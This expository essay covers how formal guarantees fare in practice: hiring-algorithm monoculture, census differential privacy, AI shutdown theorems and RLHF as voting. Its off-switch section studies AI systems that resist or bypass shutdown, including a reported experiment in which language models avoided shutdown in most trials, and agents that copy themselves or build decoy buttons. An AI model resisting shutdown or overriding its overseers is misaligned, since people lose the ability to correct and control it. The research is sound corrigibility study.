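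Forty-two pymetrics models screened applicants for more than one company, so a rejection by one company guaranteed a rejection by another. More often, companies used different models that drew on the same information. Pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, so one poor performance could affect almost a year of applications.

About 10% of people who applied for four positions were rejected for all of them, as were 4% of those who applied for ten. If every position independently rejected half of its applicants, the figures would be about 6% and 0.1%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate. At every number of applications, they found that more people were rejected for every position than would be expected if the decisions were independent. The 4% figure represents only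 about 21 of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, while the 10% figure represents more than 3,500 people.

It is less clear that monoculture caused the excess. Some applicants are better qualified than others, so employers would tend to reject the same people even if they shared no software. To address this, the researchers looked at an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The rate of systemic rejection in that experiment was close to what we would expect if employers decided independently. But the economists had designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, which removes much of the variation that would make independent employers agree. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of a shared vendor from the effect of real differences between applicants.

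A simulation gives better evidence that the rejected applicants were not simply unemployable. The researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants and obtained results for 939 of them. Each of these applicants received recommendations from at least 52 models. The researchers also simulated people applying only to models that shared applicants with the ones they had actually faced. In that simulation, people needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if rejections were independent.

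Whether systemic rejection is unfair is a further question. An employer might reply that it is entitled to use the most accurate screen, and that it does not wrong applicants just because its competitors do the same. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, answer with Joseph Fishkin's theory of *bottlenecks*, narrow points that people must pass through to reach opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to get around. They argue that such a bottleneck often violates equal opportunity even if there is a good reason for the test.

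They imagine a society in which only warriors enjoy wealth and esteem, and a single contest decides who becomes one. Giving every child the same training would make the contest fairer, but a gifted writer would still have no way to succeed, and a capable fighter whose skills the contest missed would have no second chance. On this view, the remedy is more varied paths and tests, which no fairness constraint on a single model can supply. The employer's reply is strongest when the shared screen is accurate, but Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of whether pymetrics' models were accurate.

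### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City included the impact ratio in a law specifically for hiring algorithms. Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

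The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although this might lead to a federal discrimination claim. The law also does not require auditors to check whether the tool predicts job performance, or whether one employer after another rejects the same people.

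The unit of analysis is also a problem. A vendor can give an auditor data from several employers at once, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to merge such data into a single calculation. Merging the two jobs in the table above would give a ratio of 1.0. The researchers recommend measuring adverse impact separately for each position, as existing employment standards call for.

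That would fix the aggregation problem but reduce statistical power. If only 20 people from each group applied for job A, selection rates of 70% and 50% would give a z of about 1.3, too low to rule out chance. Small employers would rarely have enough applicants for a clear result, so auditors would probably need to report both levels.

Few employers have published an audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13. The others may not have broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their software. Publishing a low ratio carries legal risk, so employers with the worst results have the most reason to decide that their software isn't covered.

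In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

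## Differential privacy in the 2020 United States census

Differential privacy protects each person separately, whereas the four-fifths rule compares groups, so a hiring model can pass it and still treat particular people badly. Differential privacy limits how much including a person's record in a dataset can reveal about them, which is close to what people want when they ask an agency to keep their answers confidential. The value assumption is therefore better supported here than in the fairness cases. But the strength of the guarantee depends on the choice of a number, ε (epsilon), and for the 2020 census the US Census Bureau chose a value so high that the theorem alone guarantees very little.

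### Limiting what one record can reveal

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people have cheated on their taxes. Each respondent secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again, saying yes for heads and no for tails. A cheat says yes with probability 3/4, three times the 1/4 probability for an honest taxpayer.

By Bayes' rule, a yes therefore triples the odds that the respondent cheated. An observer who initially put the probability at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, ends with odds of 3 to 99, or about 2.9%. The researcher can still estimate the total. If a share t of people cheated, a share 1/4 + t/2 will say yes, so from 3,000 yeses among 10,000 people the researcher can estimate that about 10% cheated, give or take two percentage points.

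This method is called randomised response, and differential privacy extends the idea to any procedure that publishes results. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

**Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].**

Changing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. In randomised response the factor is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

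Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, explain differential privacy with a fictional 52-year-old woman called Jessie. A dataset contains 523 women of her age, or 522 if someone replaces her record with a man's. If an agency publishes the exact count, an attacker who knows all the other records learns Jessie's age and sex. To prevent this, the agency can add random noise, with the probability of an error of k people proportional to e^(−ε|k|). The published count is then at most e^ε times as likely to be 523 with Jessie's record as with the man's. At ε = 0.5 that factor is 1.65, and the published count is wrong by about two people on average. At ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.11 and the average error is about ten people.

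### Outside data and repeated releases

The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows. An attacker might have every record except Jessie's, along with voter rolls, marketing files and a database that some company will leak in ten years. This information affects the attacker's starting odds, but the published figures can still multiply those odds by at most e^ε. Cleverer analysis of the figures cannot weaken the guarantee either, because it has no further access to Jessie's record.

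Separate releases combine predictably, because their ε values add up. If a respondent answers the tax question twice with fresh coins, two yeses multiply the odds that the true answer is yes by nine, which raises a suspicion of 1% to 8.3%. Five yeses raise it to 71% and ten to 99.8%. By contrast, two hiring screens that each have equal pass rates across groups can produce unequal rates when an employer combines them.

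An agency can therefore treat ε as a budget and divide it among its tables, but a smaller share makes each table less accurate. If the agency splits a total ε of 0.1 equally among ten counts, each gets 0.01 and has an average error of about 100 people, compared with about ten for a single count that used the full 0.1.

### What the definition leaves out

Differential privacy does not protect people from conclusions that could be drawn without their record. Kifer and colleagues give the example of a long study of volunteers that linked smoking to lung cancer. An insurer can use the result to charge more to a smoker born after the study ended. The inference is unwelcome, but it does not breach the smoker's confidentiality. Similarly, if nearly everyone in a neighbourhood is Hispanic, a stranger can guess that a particular resident is too, whether or not that resident answered the census.

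The basic guarantee also covers only one person at a time. If a family of five share a trait, their records together can shift the odds by a factor of up to e^(5ε), which at ε = 0.5 is about 12, compared with 1.65 for one person. The guarantee covers only what the agency publishes, so it does not protect against theft of the original records.

### The reconstruction of the 2010 census

The Census Bureau has added noise to census data since 1990, according to its *2020 census disclosure avoidance handbook*. In 2010 its main method was swapping, which exchanges the locations of some households. The Bureau then published counts for areas as small as a census block, which can contain a single person. It was much more careful with individual records, releasing only a 10% sample and no location more precise than an area of 100,000 people.

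*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) showed that this caution made little sense, because an attacker can turn the tables back into records. For example, a block might have three residents. One table shows two women, aged 30–34 and 62–64, and a man aged 40–44. A table of Asian residents shows one woman aged 30–34, and a table of white residents shows the other two people. Only one set of three records fits these tables. If a marketing file gives the younger woman's name, age and address, an attacker can add her race to it.

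The researchers did this for the whole country with 34 of the 180 sets of tables. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, they could verify from published data alone that every reconstructed record, with age given in one of 38 ranges, matched the swapped file. Among residents of these blocks whose race and ethnicity differed from the block's most common combination, an attacker could infer the reported race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people with 95% accuracy. Guessing the most common combination would have been wrong for all of them. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) reports that the Bureau could reidentify more than 52 million people in a separate internal test with commercial data.

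Several critics dispute the threat. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) responds to an earlier claim that an attacker with accurate outside data could reidentify 179 million people. It argues that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each assigning different identities to the records. This is a good objection where the tables allow several reconstructions, but the later paper identifies 97 million people in blocks where they allow only one. Others, including the demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, have argued that the attack does no better than guessing. That may be true of many matches across the whole population, but it does not explain the result for people who differ from their neighbours.

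The law requires the Bureau to keep all responses confidential, not only the sensitive ones. This includes a person's race and age, although for some people it matters little if a stranger works them out.

### The published privacy budget

In June 2021 the Bureau announced a total ε of 19.61 for its redistricting data, the block-level counts that states use to draw voting districts. Of this, 17.14 was for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing. The budget did not cover state populations, which the Bureau published without noise.

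The worst-case bound at these values is extremely weak. For the data about people alone, the factor is e^17.14, or about 28 million. Under the bound, an attacker who thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that Jessie had a certain combination of characteristics could become 96.5% sure of it. At 19.61, the factor is about 330 million. The Bureau also used a slightly looser definition, which adds an allowance δ, here one in ten billion, to the right-hand side of the inequality.

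Bureau researchers think the real protection is much stronger, for several reasons. Kifer and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Bureau, argue that no single number can summarise the guarantee. An ε of 17.14 describes the privacy loss from an almost impossibly unlucky draw of the noise. The Bureau used noise with a roughly bell-shaped distribution and tracked privacy loss with a different parameter, ρ (rho), which was 2.56 for the data about people. With such noise, the logarithm of the factor by which the output favours someone's true record over a given alternative is approximately normal, with a mean of at most ρ and a variance of at most 2ρ.

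| How often the noise is this unlucky, at the limit | Factor | A suspicion of 1% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 13 or more | 12% or more |
| About one time in 44 | 1,200 or more | 92% or more |
| Less than one time in ten billion | 28 million or more | Nearly 100% |

These figures are far more reassuring than the bare ε, although one in 44 is not rare in a country of 331 million people.

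The limit also applies to an attacker comparing two records that differ in every respect, including address. Someone who already knows Jessie's address and wants only her race can learn it only from the counts that depend on race, which used part of the budget. If those counts used a quarter of the budget, the factors in the first two rows would fall to about 1.9 and 18. Also, few real attackers would know everyone else's record. When Abowd and colleagues ran their attack against the 2020 system, they found that the system defended against it.

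That last result is valuable evidence, but it covers only attacks people have already thought of. The 2010 protections also looked adequate until someone tried reconstruction, and differential privacy was appealing because it would not depend on predicting the next attack.

At a small ε, the theorem nearly proves the claim people care about. If ε is 0.1, a suspicion of 1% can rise to at most 1.1%, so an agency can truthfully tell people that answering will make almost no difference to what anyone can infer about them from its statistics. At an ε of 17.14, the theorem supports only the claim that the Bureau measured the total privacy loss and set a limit that no outside data can raise. The finer calculations and the experiments make it plausible that people's 2020 answers are safe, at least against known attacks, but the published ε does not establish this.

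Choosing ε is also a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, complains that Bureau staff long presented the choice as a technical matter when it was one of policy. He has a point, since no theorem determines how much accuracy an agency should give up for a smaller ε.

### Accuracy for small places and minority groups

The Bureau chose a high ε because its data users wanted accurate counts, and early tests had alarmed many of them. A trial version in April 2021 had a total ε of 12.2, well below the final figure. The Bureau tuned the system so that the share of the largest racial or ethnic group in any area of at least 500 people would be within five percentage points of its share in the original count at least 95% of the time.

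Counts for smaller areas and groups have larger relative errors because the noise does not shrink with the count. An error of five people is 0.1% of a town of 5,000 but 10% of a community of 50. Noise can also make a count negative, so the Bureau adjusted the figures to be non-negative whole numbers that add up across areas. This adjustment introduces another distortion. If a group has no members on a block, its published count can be too high but never too low. Since the totals must still add up, counts tend to be too low where the group is concentrated.

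The overall loss of accuracy seems to have been modest. In *Science Advances*, Christopher Kenny, Cory McCartan and colleagues (2024) compared the 2020 method with swapping, the older method. The raw noisy counts were too inaccurate to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people, but after the adjustments the data were about as accurate as swapped data. Errors from both methods were generally no larger than other errors in the census, though they could be substantial in places with few people. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) stresses that many small local governments have no other reliable source of data, and calls confidentiality an important but not overriding objective.

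### The Alabama lawsuit and the 2026 ban on noise

Alabama sued in 2021 to stop the Bureau from using the method. A three-judge court declined to block it that June, and the state later dropped the case. States across the country drew their districts from the noisy data. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) describes another lawsuit, by America First Legal, a group co-founded by a senior White House official. The group sought new 2020 results, but a court ruled that it had sued too late. It has since refiled its case, which still challenges another of the Bureau's statistical techniques.

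The Census Bureau initially planned to use differential privacy again for the 2030 census. *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* reports that Bureau staff compared ten methods against seven criteria and chose noise with a formal guarantee to protect the total population of each block. On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* overrode that plan by banning "noise infusion" from all new Bureau statistics. It makes coarsening (rounding figures or grouping them into broader categories) the preferred method and allows the Bureau to withhold figures only as a last resort.

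According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban covers swapping as well as differential privacy, so the Bureau cannot return to its 2010 method. The ban does not apply to the published 2020 data. The Department mainly argues that noise makes statistics less accurate and undermines public trust in them. Bureau officials have added that users can see when a figure is rounded or missing, but not when noise has been added to it.

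Coarsening has no comparable guarantee, however. Suppose an agency rounds counts to the nearest ten and publishes 20 for a group of 15 that includes Jessie. An attacker who knows the other 14 members can tell that she belongs, because without her the agency would have published 10. Since 20 is impossible without her record, no finite ε bounds the risk. Rounding may still protect her well against people who know less, but the agency has to guess how much an attacker knows.

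An agency can reduce that risk by publishing less. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) notes that the last redistricting file without noise was in 1980. It had less detail on race, no counts of people of voting age, and block-level data for only some areas. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, who led the adoption of differential privacy, told reporters that most mapmakers would probably find such data unusable. He and his co-authors had already concluded that the alternatives to the 2020 system would either fail to protect people or do too much damage to redistricting data. The privacy researcher Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that banning noise does not remove the trade-off between privacy and detail.

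The Bureau plans to release trial data for 2030 in mid-2027 and make its decisions in 2028. Its leaders say that reconstructing people's answers remains unacceptable, but as of August 2026 they had not explained how they would measure that risk without differential privacy's accounting. The census may also collect less information that needs protection, because in September the Census Bureau (2026) proposed a rule restricting demographic questions on the form. Graves and Santos (2026), in *New U.S. census rule could damage electoral democracy*, say that the rule would remove the questions on race and ethnicity. It was still a proposal in mid-November.

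## The off-switch game and proofs that an AI will accept shutdown

The best-known theorem about switching off an AI shows that a robot which is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let that person switch it off. The proof is short and correct, but it assumes that the robot's beliefs are accurate and that the person decides well. Shutdown theorems depend on assumptions of this kind, which makes them more fragile than differential privacy, which protects a person's census record however much an attacker knows. The assumptions are unusually hard to satisfy in deployment because people want an off switch mainly for occasions when something has gone wrong.

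### How the game works

A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody programmed it to value survival. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), co-written by Russell, proposes removing this incentive by making the robot uncertain about its goal.

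In their game, a robot is considering one action, which is worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, and it has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

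A rational human allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. This is never less than U and never less than 0, so the same is true on average:

**E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).**

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

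Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. If the robot waits, the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The human's knowledge is worth the difference, 3.2. If waiting reduced the payoff by more than that, perhaps because of the delay, the robot would do better to act.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

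6(1 − e) − 3.2e = 6 − 9.2e.

This falls below 2.8 once e exceeds 3.2/9.2, or about 0.35. A robot that expects the human to err more often than that will bypass the human for the human's own good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. They also analyse a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have.

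### Accepting correction and remaining under control

The theorem shows that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the robot maximises the human's utility, the human knows U and chooses rationally, and asking does not reduce utility. In the off-switch game, the robot lets itself be stopped only because it calculates that this is best. This does not guarantee human control, which requires that people can stop the robot even when it calculates that stopping is a mistake.

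That calculation changes as the robot learns. In the next table, the payoffs are still +10 and −8, but the robot is increasingly sure that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, if the human never errs | Error rate above which the robot acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6.0 | 35% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9.0 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.90 | 0.8% |
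| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Deference becomes fragile long before the robot is certain of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain has no reason to wait for the human unless the human is perfectly rational.

The robot is arguably right to bypass the human if its 99% estimate is accurate. When the human errs 5% of the time, acting alone is then worth 9.82 to the human and waiting only 9.40, so the human loses control but gets a better result. *Human Control* (2023) similarly counts a shutdown problem as solved if the human's expected utility is not negative. But a robot whose estimate is badly wrong will bypass the human just as readily, and the human may be unable to tell the two robots apart.

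Designers cannot fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that excess uncertainty does more harm when the robot has many actions to choose from. They also point out that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the human's decision. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

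### A robot with the wrong beliefs

The off-switch game belongs to a framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a machine learns what a person values by interacting with them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when programmers set up the learning incorrectly.

In Carey's example, a safe action is always worth 1 to the human. A risky one is worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half, and only the human knows which case it is. The robot's code has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. A robot with this error values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human tells it.

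The error and the bad case coincide 5% of the time, and the human loses 2.5 on average as a result. Since the human can never gain more than 2, they would do better not to use the robot. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because a faulty robot calculates that it should ignore the instruction to shut down.

This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the robot has correct beliefs about the human's values. The sign error violates that assumption, and more observation cannot correct the error because the robot misinterprets whatever it learns. Carey argues that a guarantee that depends on the robot's whole model of human values being right is "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

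Hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown instruction works better. The human can order the safe action first and then order a shutdown. A working robot follows the first order and earns 1. A faulty one ignores it but stops at the second and earns 0, so the average is 0.9. This relies on only one small piece of code, which programmers could check much more thoroughly than an entire model of human values. But it fails if the robot can avoid situations where the human can order a shutdown, which a faulty robot then has a reason to do.

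### A robot that knows more than the human

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption but kept the human perfectly rational. In one of their examples, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files by running a piece of code. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

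| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average result is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, so the best possible assistant sometimes acts without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational.

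Giving the user more information can improve the average result but leave the user with less say. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best assistant always asks if the user sees only the first digit. If the user sees the full version number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average result rises from 1 to 1.33.

Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring to the human is again among the best policies if the human knows everything the robot knows, or if the robot can communicate everything it has observed. There is no such guarantee if the robot can communicate only part of what it has observed, and letting it communicate slightly more can even make it defer less. This is discouraging for highly capable systems, whose users may have time to read only a fraction of what the systems have observed.

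### Corrigibility and indifference

Uncertainty is one way to make a machine accept shutdown. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes two others. Designers can make the machine indifferent to shutdown, or make it behave as if shutdown were certain not to happen.

Nate Soares and three co-authors set out the goal of this research in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. They wanted a machine that shuts down when someone presses a button, has no incentive to prevent or cause someone pressing it, builds only machines that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. They also proved that agents that maximise expected utility often have an incentive to interfere with the button.

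Rewarding a machine for shutting down could make it accept shutdown, but if the reward is large, the machine will shut itself down at once. Stuart Armstrong's proposal, *utility indifference*, sets the reward equal to what the machine would have expected to receive by continuing. If the amount is exactly right, the machine gains nothing by resisting shutdown or by shutting itself down.

A small change in reward can upset this balance. In one of Carey's examples, a faulty robot is indifferent to shutdown once it reaches the place where the human can stop it, but it can also take a route around that place. The robot allows itself to be stopped if the detour would slightly reduce its reward. But if the detour would slightly increase its reward, perhaps because the robot can reuse the switch's parts, it takes the detour and the disaster follows.

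### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Thornley (2024) proved three theorems in *The shutdown problem* that explain why such a balance is rare. The theorems guarantee that, under certain conditions, an agent will interfere with its shutdown button. "Preference" here describes how an agent reliably chooses, so the theorems do not depend on whether machines have desires.

According to the first theorem, an agent will try to prevent its button from being pressed if it prefers the outcomes in which the button stays unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers the others. The proof needs six conditions. Most are standard in decision theory, such as transitivity (an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z). A less familiar one is that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself, only about its consequences.

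The second theorem shows that a useful agent will usually have such preferences. For example, suppose an agent discovers between zero and five facts before it shuts down, in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer when the length of life is the same. The six possible short lives and six possible long ones form 36 pairs. If the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that it ranks any two options or treats them as exactly equal, it can be indifferent between the short life and the long one in at most six of these pairs. In at least 30, it has a reason to hasten or delay its shutdown.

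The third theorem concerns patience. A more patient agent can do more useful work, but it will also give up more to keep running. For example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering tomorrow's 101.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but stop when asked, either because it takes the request as evidence that continuing would do harm or because it cares about respecting requests. The second reason would violate the condition about tampering.

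The appeal to evidence repeats the argument of the off-switch game and fails for the same reason, as the sign error in Carey's example shows. Caring about requests is more promising, but Thornley doubts that anyone can reliably train an agent to do it. An agent that learns not to block a button in training might still build a decoy button, make threats or copy itself elsewhere. Thorstad replies that an agent can be far from perfectly obedient and still heed an urgent warning of catastrophe. This disagreement is about what training produces, so the theorems cannot settle it.

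### Incomplete preferences

Thornley's own solution gives up completeness. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Their preferences are incomplete because adding chips to the mint does not make them prefer it to pistachio.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents that have preferences between possible lives of the same length but choose at random between lives of different lengths. This condition is called POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". POST and some further conditions together imply that the agent maximises expected utility as if it could not affect when it will be shut down, so it will not give up anything to hasten or delay shutdown.

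This guarantee doesn't require a rational human or a robot with the right values, so it would cover even an agent that cares only about making paperclips. But training must instil POST, and the agent must then keep it. An agent with incomplete preferences can accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off, which might give it a reason to complete its preferences. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid such trades by making a plan and sticking to it. POST also covers only shutdown, while full corrigibility requires, for example, that an agent accept changes to its goals.

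The main objection is that agents of this kind can achieve much less than ordinary ones. Researchers have trained simple versions to collect coins in small grid worlds, where an agent can lengthen its run by pressing a button. They measure "usefulness" by comparing the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected *in a run of that length*. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run 100. An agent that picks each length half the time and then collects every coin gets a perfect usefulness score but averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would get 100. Thorstad notes that this gap can grow without limit. A perfect score therefore does not show that the agent is as useful as it could be. Some of the loss is deliberate, since ordinary agents resist shutdown because they seek the benefits of a longer run.

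### Rewarding deference directly

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) takes a more direct approach by giving the agent separate scores for waiting for approval, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes and doing its task. The weights on these scores are far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for failing to wait. Nayebi proves that in a single round, every optimal agent waits for approval, leaves the off switch alone and tells the truth.

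Waiting earns +1 and the alternatives earn −1, so the agent waits no matter how certain it is or how badly the human decides. This avoids the weaknesses of the off-switch game, but mainly by assuming the deference that the game tried to derive. Nayebi also proves that human control and human benefit don't guarantee each other. For example, an obedient agent will carry out a harmful action if the human approves it. The proof that people benefit has to assume a vigilant human who switches the agent off whenever continuing would be worse on average.

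Another theorem allows for error in learning the scores. The probability of failure stays below a bound that shrinks with the error, but the theorem requires the learned scores to be close to the true ones in *every* possible situation, including those that never came up in training. Nayebi describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning one of data coverage and generalisation, but Thornley thinks most of the difficulty lies there.

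The version for many rounds has a further weakness. Let γ (gamma) be the value the agent places on a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible total score in a round. One margin is at most the weight on avoiding irreversible changes. The largest total is more than four times that weight, because it also includes three larger weights. So γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8, which means γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent values a reward two rounds away at less than 1.3% of an immediate one, so it would be a poor choice for any long project.

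The promise of net benefit over many rounds is even weaker, because the bound guarantees a net benefit only if every safe step earns the maximum possible task score and the agent makes no errors in learning or planning. The single-round result does not have this limitation.

### Whether trained models meet the assumptions

In the off-switch game, a machine defers only if its uncertainty about its goal is well calibrated. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that real systems usually treat their goals as settled, but acknowledges rival conjectures. Experiments have mostly measured whether models resist shutdown, which is easier to observe than what they are uncertain about.

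Thorstad describes the most comprehensive of these experiments, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Instructing the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that explaining that complying meant asking for the next problem as usual eliminated resistance in the three models they tested.

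A clearer request is better evidence of what the user wants, so these results are compatible with the off-switch game. But a model that simply obeyed the most emphatic instruction would behave the same way, and it might ignore an off switch if a later instruction were more emphatic. Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm, so the results are weak evidence about how a model would respond to a shutdown request meant to prevent a catastrophe.

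POST is easier to test, because researchers can train for it and then measure how an agent chooses. Thornley et al. found in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* that simple grid-world agents learned both to collect coins effectively and to choose randomly between short and long runs. Thorstad describes a similar result from Carissa Cullen and colleagues, whose deep reinforcement-learning agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures, also in grid worlds. But Thornley's theorem covers only agents that satisfy POST completely, and near-success in a small grid is weak evidence that training could produce POST in agents that work outside grid worlds.

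## Voting axioms for training AI on human preferences

The robot in the off-switch game has to learn what one person wants, but companies that train language models have to learn from many people, who often disagree. The standard method combines their judgments into a single score for each response, which makes it a voting rule, though developers usually treat it as statistics. Researchers have recently tested the method against axioms from voting theory, proved that it can violate some very modest ones, and designed alternatives that satisfy them. This work helps developers decide how to count votes, but it does much less to show that a model represents people fairly, because that also depends on who votes and what they vote on.

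### How a reward model counts votes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer shows annotators two responses to the same prompt and asks which is better. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each response y a score r(y), and trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. The fit usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers y to z is

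**Pr[y preferred to z] = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).**

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Fitting means finding the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

This method is sensible if the annotators are all trying to judge the same thing and sometimes make mistakes, but it behaves differently if they want different things. Suppose 60 annotators rank response A over B over C, and 40 rank B over C over A. If every annotator compares every pair, the best-fitting scores are 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C.

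| Pair | What annotators chose | What the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% prefer A | 42% prefer A |
| A or C | 60% prefer A | 78% prefer A |
| B or C | 100% prefer B | 82% prefer B |

A majority prefers A to each rival, but B gets the highest score. The model cannot match all three pairwise results with one score per response, so it exactly matches each response's average win rate, which is 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C. Raising a response's score always raises its predicted average, so the response with the highest average win rate must have the highest score.

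The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks options by their average success against all the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitting a Bradley-Terry model always gives the Borda ranking if the data are unlimited, all pairs are equally likely to come up, and each response can have any score.

B has some claim to win, since nobody ranks it last and 40 people rank A last. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses, and that its critics think it favours bland ones. A developer can switch from one rule to another without noticing. According to the survey, many prominent projects replace the annotators' split on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. The fit then ranks responses by how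 many majority contests they win, which puts A first.

The mix of responses also affects the result. If the developer adds three paraphrases of A, and annotators like all four versions equally, each version of A wins 54% of its comparisons and B wins 52%. A now ranks above B, although no annotator has changed their mind. Language models produce many near-duplicates, so this could easily happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but someone has to decide which responses count as similar.

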